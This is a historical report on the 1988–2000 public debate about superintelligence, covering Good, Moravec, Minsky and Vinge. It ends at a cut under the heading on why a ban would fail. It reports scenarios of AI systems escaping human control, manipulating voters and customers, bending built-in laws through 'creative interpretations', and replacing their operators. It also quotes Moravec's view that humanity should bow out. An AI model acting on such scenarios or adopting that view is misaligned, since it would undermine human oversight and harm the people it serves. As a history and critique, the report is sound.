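# The 1990s public debate on superintelligence and the obsolescence of humanity

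## What the debate was about and where it took place

Between 1988 and 2000, a small number of roboticists, computer scientists and writers told the public that machines would soon be more intelligent than humans, and that humans might not remain the leading form of intelligence on Earth for long afterwards. Several expected machines to surpass humans within a few decades. Some welcomed the prospect and some feared it, while most of their colleagues in artificial intelligence (AI) ignored it or thought it absurd. The debate took place in popular books, magazines, newspapers and early internet discussion lists, and only rarely in academic journals.

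The forecasts concerned what writers now call superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested using the word for an intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

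Participants often conflated three claims about such machines. The first was that machines will surpass us, meaning that they will think better than we do. The second was that machines will replace us as the leading form of intelligence, which this report calls succession, whether a writer hoped for it or dreaded it. The third was that we will lose control, meaning that AI systems will operate outside anyone's control and nobody will be able to readily regain it. None of these claims entails the others. A machine could outthink every human being and still do what its owners ask. People could deliberately hand the world over to machines, as some writers in the 1990s more or less recommended. They could also lose control and still live in comfort. The claims also need different evidence. A graph of rising computer speeds has some bearing on whether machines will surpass us, but none on what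 the machines would want or what people would let them do.

Uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. It makes it harder to say whether humanity would be replaced, because uploaded minds might count as people. That depends on whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would still be the same person, questions that Chalmers treats as open to argument. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The phrase came into general use only after 2000, but it fits much of what earlier writers worried about, including futures in which people survive as pets.

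### Butler and Turing

The idea of mechanical successors to humanity is almost as old as Darwin's theory. Samuel Butler, later known for the satirical novel *Erewhon*, spent four years in New Zealand as a young man and read *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on evolution and mechanisation in the nineteenth century. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines", signed "Cellarius".

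The letter, which appears in full in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, treats machines as a new kingdom of life, all descended from the lever. Butler argues that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, and that the watch may one day drive the larger clock to extinction. He says people are making their own successors as the dominant creatures on earth, and that man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He expects the machines to treat people kindly, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and build their young, at least until they develop reproductive organs of their own. He nevertheless calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if readers find this impossible, this proves their servitude has already begun.

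Much of this is a joke, but Butler's description is precise. Machines succeed humans without humans going extinct. People lose control because they have come to depend on the machines and spend their working lives tending them, not because any machine rebels or plots.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, said in a BBC broadcast of May 1951 that if machines came to think better than we do, we should feel humbled as a species. He thought this would be so even if we could keep them subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would probably come within a thousand years. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a radio discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip our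 feeble powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

Historians disagree about how far Turing was joking. Some think he was gently mocking people who panicked about machines, and others think he was satirizing intellectuals who feared for their position. He moves from machines surpassing humans to machines taking control with little more than the word "therefore", and many writers in the 1990s took the same step just as quickly.

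### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, supplied a mechanism. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The core of the argument takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
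2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and so on. Good called this runaway an "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

Good attached a proviso to the last step: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The machine itself is supposed to tell people how to control it, so they need a cooperative machine before they know how to keep one cooperative. Good offered no method for getting one, though he found it curious that people so seldom raised the matter outside science fiction. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints the full paragraph, including that remark. Later writers have not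 always kept the proviso. Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation just before it, which makes the passage read as a simple promise.

Chalmers also put the argument into a form that is easier to test. He distinguishes AI, which is at human level or above; "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and "AI++", which is superintelligence. He argues that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of inclination, or active prevention. The qualification matters because Good's reasoning is about what machines *could* design, and that ability has no effect unless it is used. The argument also assumes that intelligence is one thing that we can compare across systems. Good's brief argument also doesn't rule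 out that progress levels off, as it would if each generation improved on its parent by half as much as the parent improved on its own, even if the series went on forever.

Readers often confuse the intelligence explosion with a related argument about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. The argument assumes that computer speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that human-level machines take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so speed would pass every finite limit within that time if the laws of physics allowed it. Chalmers points out that either explosion could happen without the other. For example, machines could become faster without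 becoming more intelligent.

Good was already working towards his 1965 paper when he wrote *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), and he was well aware of how much could go wrong. He argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead. He wanted there to be a single machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations. His guess for the date was 1978. In the 1965 paper, he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within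 the twentieth century.

Both dates passed without one. Good's thoughts on control have lasted better, and the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), collects several of them in the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained that a switch on the power supply might not help, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He asked for an association to study the question and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. That is a fair criticism of the 1965 passage,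 but rather unfair to Good given what he wrote in 1959 and 1970.

### AI around 1990

The state of AI around 1990 gave little reason to expect superintelligence soon. Progress was most visible in chess. In 1988 Deep Thought, a machine built by students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat a grandmaster in tournament play, though the world champion Garry Kasparov defeated it easily the following year. Robotics was far behind. No robot could clear a table, and mobile robots struggled to get around an ordinary cluttered room.

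Commercial AI had been through a boom and then a disappointment. The boom rested on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions using a large stock of if-then rules. One vendor's brochure announced that the firm had "built a better brain". Many of these programs ran on Lisp machines, costly computers designed for Lisp, the most popular programming language in AI; manufacturers had built perhaps 7,000 of them by 1988. The leading researchers Roger Schank and John McDermott had warned in 1984 of an "AI winter", a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders. According to the archived encyclopedia article *AI winter*, the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, the American military's Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, and expert systems had slowly declined to their low point by 1993. Japan's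 Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme begun in 1982, ended in commercial failure. In 1988 the American news magazine *Insight* described the history of the whole field since 1956 as one of "fits and starts".

The power of computer hardware had grown at a remarkably even rate for decades, through good and bad years for AI, and engineers could measure it, usually in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Progress towards intelligence had no agreed unit, so forecasters who wanted a date worked from the hardware. They estimated how much computation a human brain performs, extended the hardware trend until a computer matched it, and assumed that suitable programs would arrive at about that time or somewhat later. Vinge acknowledged that he based his forecast "largely" on the hardware trend.

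People at the time noticed two weaknesses in the method. One is the estimate of the brain's computing power. Vinge describes a workshop on thinking machines held in August 1992 by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. A minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. The majority expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computer power doubles every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about twenty years to close and a factor of ten billion about sixty-six. A disagreement about neurons could therefore move the predicted date by nearly half a century, even among people who agreed on how fast computers were improving.

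The other weak point is software. A computer as powerful as a brain does nothing intelligent without the right program, and the hardware curve doesn't show when that program will be written. Vinge conceded that the software would probably take many false starts, so he expected self-aware machines only once hardware was well beyond the brain's power. In 2010, Chalmers judged that software had always been the bigger bottleneck and that extrapolating from hardware was a poor guide. The critics in the 1990s had a good case here, because the curve showed that one obstacle was shrinking but not how many others there were.

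### Outlets and readers

Chalmers writes that Good's paper had been "largely unappreciated" by academics, and the later discussion developed mostly outside universities. He suspects that its speculative flavour put scholars off.

*Omni* was a glossy American monthly that published both science reporting and science fiction. Vinge's list of his own writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives an opinion piece in *Omni* in January 1983 as his first published work on what he called the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. His longer paper of 1993 began as a talk at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, and *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version that winter. The *Review*, a descendant of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, had a smaller readership drawn from the Californian counterculture,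 with interests in ecology, tools and, quite early, personal computers. *Scientific American* reached working scientists, engineers, teachers and serious amateurs, and lent more respectability than the others. *Wired*, founded in San Francisco in 1993, was written for people who were building the internet industry or hoped to join it. In Britain, newspapers and broadcasters carried the forecasts to a much wider audience, most of whom would never have bought any of these magazines.

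Most of the main participants wrote a trade science book, which had room for a complete case and reached the educated public who bought popular physics and biology. The debate also took place on mailing lists, where subscribers argued by email. The Extropians, enthusiasts for overcoming human limits through technology, launched the best-known list in 1991. Much of the technical discussion took place there, among a few committed people. The subscribers had agreed to keep the early messages private, so Muehlhauser could collect only the later ones. The surviving record of the early 1990s therefore consists more of finished essays and books than of the arguments behind them.

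These outlets affected the arguments as well as their reach. Magazine essays are not refereed, and their authors do not have to answer objections in the next issue. A striking comparison or a firm date also reaches more people than a list of premises. This may be one reason claims about surpassing, replacement and control so often appeared in a single sentence.

The starting and closing dates were chosen partly for convenience, since Good and Vinge had both published on the subject before 1988. But in that year *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, gave general readers a book-length case that machines would surpass humans. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took such forecasts seriously and called in *Wired* for an end to some of the research. By then a few younger participants had begun to treat the control of superintelligent machines as a separate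 research problem.

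## Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky on robots as humanity's children

Hans Moravec came to the subject of mechanical successors through his work on robots that barely worked. The science fiction writer Charles Platt reports in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile, that Moravec spent most of the 1970s trying to get a robot to cross a room by itself. By 1979 he had one that reached its goal three times out of four, though it took five hours to travel 90 feet.

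Computers of the same period did well at tasks people find hard, such as proving theorems and solving calculus problems. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, rated these programs about level with college freshmen. But the best programs for controlling a robot arm needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Moravec attributed this difference to evolution. Animals have lived or died by their ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has organised large parts of the brain for the purpose. People don't notice the skill because everybody has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and humans do it badly. He therefore thought that AI had dealt with only about a millionth of the problem, and that the rest would need far more powerful computers.

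Moravec set out what intelligent machines would mean for humanity in *Mind Children* (1988) and again, with new figures, in *Robot* (1998). In a passage of the first book reproduced on the website organism.earth, he foresees a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He also compares the machines of the day to newborns that need a parent's constant care. Kirkus Reviews (1988) missed the prediction of usurpation, saying that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec favoured symbiosis.

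### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's dates depend on a comparison between one piece of nervous tissue, the retina, and a computer program. His 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* gives the calculation in full. The retina contains a thin layer of circuitry that detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second in each, for a total of ten million detections a second. From his work on robot vision, Moravec knew that an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. To match the retina, a computer must therefore execute about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

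Moravec then scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain. For *Mind Children*, he scaled by the number of neurons, as he later explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and arrived at ten trillion operations per second. In *The Universal Robot*, he described this as equivalent to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers, each with the computing power of one retina.

Moravec estimated that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that rate, the ten-thousandfold gain that a 1993 supercomputer needed to match the brain would take about 27 years, until about 2020. Robots need cheap computers, which had further to go. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, equated the brain with a million personal computers. A millionfold gain takes forty years, which puts a robot with human abilities in the 2030s.

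Moravec's estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain changed over the years. *The Age of Robots* puts the brain at ten trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS, but gives the human-class robot only 3 million. The lower figure looks like a slip, because Moravec multiplies the power of each earlier generation by about thirty to get the next, and thirty times the third generation would be 30 million, the figure in his 1994 talk. By 1999 he had raised the estimate to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, because he was now scaling by size instead of by neurons. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's circuitry, so he multiplied the retina's computing power by that ratio and rounded up.

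Raising the requirement tenfold should have delayed the forecast by almost seven years at the old rate, when computer power for a given price doubled every two years. Moravec still expected a human-level robot by 2040. He had some room for this because the doubling time had fallen to one year in the 1990s. At that rate, the millionfold gap he saw between a personal computer and a brain would have closed in twenty years, and he allowed thirty or forty.

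If computing power grows exponentially, a tenfold error in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would shift his forecast by only a few years. But his error could have been much larger. He assumed that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per gram as the retina, and that a program that detects edges and movement does everything important that the retina's circuitry does. At the workshop Vinge described, some participants suspected that single neurons compute far more than such a comparison implies.

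In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online preview of *Robot*, Moravec (1998) checked the new estimate of 100 million MIPS against the brain's memory capacity. Computers that people like using have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each synapse stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which fits the estimate. This agreement offers only limited support, because the byte per synapse was a guess and the ratio of memory to speed reflected what computer buyers would accept.

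The mathematician Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, granted that Moravec had argued more carefully than most forecasters. Penrose said the case might not be absurd if thinking is nothing but computation, though nobody knew enough about the parts of the brain to extrapolate from one of them with much confidence. He also disliked the word "equivalence". A spider can't do the enormous calculations that scientists run on computers, so a general-purpose computer that can do everything a spider does must be far superior to it in other respects. This is a good objection to Moravec's animal labels, but it won't reassure anyone who fears the machines, because by the same reasoning a computer equivalent to a human would already be far superior to humans in other respects.

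### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected the software to come from robotics, with sales of each useful robot paying for the development of a better one. He expected the series to roughly repeat the evolution of animal minds, and divided it into four generations of "universal robots", machines that can do many different jobs by running different programs. The dates and the first column of powers below come from Moravec in 1993, and the second column from him in 1999.

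| Generation | Dates | Power, 1993 version | Power, 1999 version | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS (reptile) | 5,000 MIPS (lizard) | Perceiving, moving and handling things in general |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS (mammal) | 100,000 MIPS (mouse) | Learning from reward and punishment |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS (primate) | 5,000,000 MIPS (monkey) | Simulating the world |
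| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS (human) | 100,000,000 MIPS (human) | Reasoning |

A first-generation robot follows its program when it cleans or makes deliveries, and has, in Moravec's words, "the personality of a washing machine". If the kitchen is too cramped for one step of a recipe, the owner must change the kitchen or find a new program. A second-generation robot makes several false starts and then finds its own way around the problem. It has separate "conditioning modules", small programs that send a positive signal when, for example, a job goes quickly, and a negative one when the robot hits something. These signals gradually shape what the robot likes to do.

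The third generation simulates its actions before carrying them out, so it makes most of its mistakes in the simulation. The simulation also includes people, so if asked why there are candles on the table, the robot can reply that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. Moravec gives this example as evidence of "a kind of consciousness". The fourth generation adds reasoning programs based on existing AI programs. When told that water is running in the bathtub, it works out that the tub will overflow and goes to turn off the tap. It can also accept a general purpose, such as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot". Moravec expected these robots to design their own successors, which connects his scheme to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

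Moravec's dates are for robots that people can afford. He expected factory supercomputers to provide 100 million MIPS by 2025, ten times what he then thought was needed to match a human brain. By his numbers, a few large installations would have enough power for a human-level mind years before any robot did. In his story these computers write programs for robots, and he gave little thought to what else a company or a government might do with them.

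Moravec's earlier forecasts had been inaccurate. He told Platt that in the 1970s he had expected human equivalence by the mid-1980s, and that in about 1978 he had put it another twenty years away. He then collected a hundred data points on the history of computing and redid his calculations more carefully. To his credit, he also wrote that if he was wrong, researchers would one day find particular animal or human skills that robots still could not manage even with as much computer power as a whole brain.

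### The retirement of the human race

In Moravec's economic forecast, which begins well before robots reach the human level, cheap robots take over farming and manufacturing, and people move into services until almost everybody earns a living by amusing somebody else. Moravec expected this arrangement to break down. Service workers buy food with the money that farm and factory workers spend on services, but the robots that replace those workers don't spend wages. Money would pile up in the automated industries, and in the extreme case robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could buy.

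Owners would still receive profits, but Moravec doubted that a large majority with free time and the vote would tolerate a small class of hereditary capitalists. James Albus, who headed the automation division of the American National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s that every citizen should hold shares in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec preferred to tax the robot companies and pay out the money through the social security system, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He called this the "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". By about 2040, he told Platt, robots would do every job at least as well as people.

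Moravec thought people would enjoy a life with little work. He wrote that hunter-gatherers in a good climate had worked a few hours at a time and spent the rest of the day with their children or friends. His modern example was Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money paid foreign workers to do much of the labour and most citizens seemed content. The example supports his claim that people can live happily without much work, but it doesn't show that they could control robots more intelligent than themselves, because the foreign workers are no more intelligent than the citizens who employ them.

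In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of *Robot* for *SIAM News*, the mathematician James Case (2000) found this part of the book much more interesting than its account of the distant future. Moravec pictured employment as a triangle, with low-paid work at the broad base, and expected robots to enter at the bottom and push people upwards until they left through the top. Case replied that automation was actually removing the jobs in the middle, those of middle managers and skilled production workers, and leaving work that was either too complex for a machine or not worth building one for. He expected people to leave through both the top and the bottom. He still agreed that most human labourers would probably be unemployable at any wage within forty years.

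### Laws built into the machines

A retired population needs some way to make the robot companies go on paying. Moravec proposed several safeguards.

- Only humans vote. Robots pay the taxes that human voters set, and he saw little reason for guilt about this, since engineers could build a robot to enjoy its position.
- The companies obey from within. A company's reasoning programs would make the plans, but much simpler conditioning modules would determine which outcomes it wants. Into these modules people would write the whole body of corporate law, as a more elaborate version of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics.
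- The companies police one another. Each has built-in clauses that oblige it to cut off any company that breaks the law, or to use force against it.
- Antitrust clauses limit collusion, and make any company that grows too large divide into competitors.
- Minds that want to grow without limit must leave Earth. A person who wants to become an unrestricted machine gives up legal standing as a human, with the income and the vote, and receives a payment large enough to settle in space.

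This is far more detailed than anything in Good's 1965 paper. Moravec also anticipated a form of the problem that researchers now study as alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. He warned that law-abiding companies might find "creative interpretations of the laws", which people would have to correct during "a period of tuning". But tuning works only if people notice an error in time to correct it, and these companies would be much more intelligent than the people checking them. Moravec didn't explain how the checking would work.

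Voting gives humans less control over the companies than it appears to. The companies depend on selling to humans, so they will study human psychology in ever greater detail. Moravec expected superintelligences to manipulate people with subtle cues and nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers", as a routine part of business. He didn't connect this with elections, although the customers and the voters are the same people. He also expected taxes to be the companies' largest expense. A company that can influence what people buy therefore has a strong reason to influence how they vote on its taxes, unless a built-in law forbids it. Voters would have to think of that law and want it.

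Mutual policing can deal with one rogue company among many honest ones, but it is less useful if many companies carry the same badly drafted clause, because the companies doing the policing would share the offender's fault. Platt objected that Moravec was adding a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the whole system seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought everything would depend on how people made it, and that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did and would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

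The arrangement for space weakens the rest of Moravec's plan the most. High taxes and strict rules on Earth give companies a reason to move their research to the asteroids. If a company then goes bankrupt, its research division is left in space with no owner or supervisor, even though no machine has rebelled. Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He calls these divisions, together with the former humans who have emigrated, "Exes". The divisions' built-in laws matter less and less as they redesign themselves without human voters, and the former humans never had such laws. Exes compete with fewer restrictions, so they develop faster than anything on Earth. Moravec suggested that the police clauses might grow into a planetary defence, but Earth would then have to hold off the faster-developing Exes indefinitely.

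Moravec gave a reason to hope that Exes would behave decently. They would live for a very long time and remember billions of others, so a reputation for honesty would bring them better trading partners. This argument is sensible for beings that can offer each other something, but it gives much less protection to retired humans, who by then would have little to trade. Nearby, he wrote that any entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten, and that this may routinely happen to humans who wait too long to leave Earth.

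Moravec never promised that the safeguards would last. He saw control of the machines as a way to keep humanity comfortable in its old age. In his synopsis of *Robot*, his second book, he wrote that people could persuade "tame" superintelligences to support them for a while, but that the future belongs to the "wild" ones. He thought humanity should give its successors every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He told Platt that humanity would not last long once the machines in space took an interest in Earth, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless".

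### Minsky's replacement brains

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar conclusion but started from the shortcomings of human beings. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an article for *Scientific American*, Minsky (1994) wrote that average lifespans had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but hardly anyone lived beyond 115, and centuries of better medicine had not changed that. Natural selection favours genes that help people to have children early, and does little for people after they have raised those children. Surgeons might replace hearts and bones, but replacing a brain with somebody else's would destroy the person, because the person's knowledge is in the old brain.

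Minsky thought human memory was surprisingly small. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took tests of what they remembered. Nobody could learn more than about 2 bits per second for long. Someone who kept this up for twelve hours every day would store about three billion bits in a century, which is less than a compact disc holds. At that rate, of 86,400 bits a day, it would take about four years to memorise Shakespeare.

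Moravec's estimate of one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses is more than 250,000 times Landauer's three billion bits. The two figures are compatible because Moravec was estimating what the tissue might store, and Landauer what people can recall in a test. Minsky conceded that the experiments were not much like real life, but he saw no evidence that people learn faster outside the laboratory and thought skills such as skiing were probably no different.

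Minsky proposed replacing the brain piece by piece using nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of materials and machines atom by atom. If a brain has a trillion parts, a million construction machines that each make a thousand parts per second could make them all in about seventeen minutes. The copy would need to reproduce only enough of what each part does for the other parts to work, not every detail of every cell. Events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells, so Minsky thought that engineers could design minds that think a million times faster than humans and experience half a minute as if it were a year.

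This last step doesn't follow, because a brain has an enormous number of slow components working at once, so faster components don't guarantee faster thought. Penrose had already remarked, in The New York Review of Books, that forecasts based on the speed of transistors were rasher than those of Moravec, who at least tried to estimate the total amount of computation. Minsky himself thought machines needed much more than speed, and wrote that every machine so far lacked dozens or hundreds of the ingredients of human thought. People cope when something goes wrong because they have several ways of representing a problem and can switch between them, while a typical program has only one and breaks down when that one fails. He didn't say when machines might do better.

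Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences and informally polled them about living for five hundred years. At least three quarters seemed to think that human lives were already too long. They expected to be bored or to outlive their friends. His scientist friends had few such worries and said they could use several centuries. The audiences' response amazed him, and he wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous. He did not report how many people responded, and the polls did not ask about handing the world to machines. Still, they are a rare case of a forecaster asking for the public's views, though he treated the response as a sign of a problem.

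Minsky answers the question in his title, "Yes, but they will be our children." He took the phrase "mind-children" from Moravec and saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". His only advice on control is that people must take care with anything that can reproduce itself. He asks what the mind-children should know, how many there should be and who should decide, but he doesn't answer, and he never asks whether they would do what anyone wanted. That omission is understandable if a person replaces his own brain bit by bit and remains the same person, because there is then nobody else to control. But Minsky also wanted to build entirely new minds, which would not be the same people as their makers and might not be people at all.

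### Critics and replies

Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reports the comparison but gives no reasons for it. Calling the book dangerous is a claim about how it might affect readers. Moravec taught that the disappearance of the human race could be a form of progress, and someone who believes this has less reason to resist whatever brings it about. The comparison would be absurd as a judgement of Moravec's intentions, since he wanted everyone to have a good income and excellent medical care, and proposed no violence.

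Platt pressed Moravec on consent, asking about people who do not love "the rolling boulder of progress". Moravec replied that they would get used to it and that nobody would force anything on them. They would choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and so on. Yet he had just said that progress "is inflicted on people" as evolution is, and that people like himself were mosquitoes pushing at the boulder. Both statements can be true, because each customer may choose freely without anyone ever having chosen the overall result.

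When Platt spoke of humanity's demise, Moravec answered, "I don't consider it a demise." He said that the robots would continue humanity, and that a new generation of children doesn't make the previous one extinct. This assumes that the robots would inherit what people value, as children are supposed to. He also thought that the machines would be curious about their origins and would recreate past people in perfect simulations, working backwards from the present positions of atoms. Penrose had rejected this idea outright in The New York Review of Books, writing that no increase in computer power would make it possible and that nobody could ever know the physical state of the world accurately enough.

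Penrose's main objection was that Moravec had not told his readers which parts of the book were established science and which were speculation, or that the whole argument rested on a controversial assumption. Computation might imitate a person's behaviour without producing consciousness. In that case, Penrose warned in The New York Review of Books, people who followed Moravec would leave the planet to "insentient robots". Penrose believed that conscious thought involves physical processes that no computer can imitate, and so that computers would never truly understand anything and would stay subservient. Subservience doesn't easily follow from a lack of understanding, because a system might escape human control without understanding anything. Penrose seems to have felt this, since he was also alarmed by how calmly Moravec wrote about computer viruses that might evolve beyond anyone's control.

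Moravec (1995) critically reviewed Penrose's next book in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*. In *Robot*, he addressed nine objections to thinking machines, following the form of a famous paper by Turing. Easton (1999) lists the objections in *The Reference Library*, a review column in the science fiction magazine *Analog*. They include the claims that machines have no souls, that they can do only what people program them to do, and that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful. Easton sided with Moravec but thought that both camps held their beliefs with almost religious conviction.

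The philosopher Colin McGinn, reviewing *Robot* for the *New York Times*, relied on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person follows rules for answering in Chinese without understanding the language. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, replied that a human working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He argued that any understanding would lie in the changing patterns on a mountain of paper, and that the person's own lack of understanding was irrelevant. McGinn and Searle would deny that patterns can understand anything, so the letter mostly restates the disagreement.

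Reviewers with a scientific background were kinder to the second book than Penrose had been to the first. *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (Casti, 1999) reviewed it in *Nature* alongside a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Casti recommended both and left readers to decide whether Moravec's future was a nightmare or a utopian fantasy, though he also called the books a blueprint for pushing humans "off centre-stage". Case wrote that the history of AI offered little support for Moravec's thesis but that his defence of it deserved thought. Neither reviewer discussed the laws that Moravec wanted to build into the machines.

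## Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper on the end of the human era

Moravec and Minsky described humanity's successors in some detail, but Vinge, who worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University, doubted that anyone could. He recalled in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus* that he had first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a 1983 column for *Omni*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He wrote that science fiction writers already faced this problem, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between for its world to be intelligible.

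Ten years later Vinge presented his full argument to an audience of engineers at the Vision-21 symposium, held on 30 and 31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the symposium, and a volunteer group of Lewis scientists and engineers who wanted a place to discuss speculative ideas hosted it. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), listeners at the group's in-house meetings filled in a worksheet on what was positive and interesting about an idea before turning to what was wrong with it. The organisers invited keynote speakers who had contributed to two different fields. Moravec, another keynote speaker, gave his talk *The Universal Robot*. One contributed paper proposed a survey and eventual colonisation of the Milky Way.

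NASA's catalogue entry for the proceedings, *Vision 21*, describes the event's aim as stimulating thought about the science that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. The sponsorship therefore doesn't mean that NASA expected the human era to end. Vinge told the audience that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended."

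### Four routes and a runaway

Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce an intelligence greater than any human's:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
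- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Having several possible routes also made Vinge more confident, since only one has to work. But all except the biological one depend on better computer hardware, so three routes would be blocked if hardware stopped improving. He expected the event between 2005 and 2030.

Vinge added to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion an argument about how fast different kinds of mind can test ideas. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, in which variations are tested in the real world over generations. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that computers would run such simulations much faster than humans, and that any person or machine with this advantage could use it to create still more intelligent minds in even less time.

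The analogy works best for problems that a computer can simulate accurately, such as the layout of a chip, and less well for a new drug, which researchers still have to test on patients. Vinge nevertheless expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He thought it might begin by accident, with researchers adjusting a few parameters in a model that had been "catatonic" until then. He could compare the state of the world a month or two later, or even a day or two, only to the rise of humankind among the animals.

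Vinge called this event the Singularity because it is a point where people must discard their old models. He explained in 1998 that he had borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where it marks a place where a smooth, simple model fails, and that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recorded, for a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential because, once it existed, the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

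### Why a ban would fail

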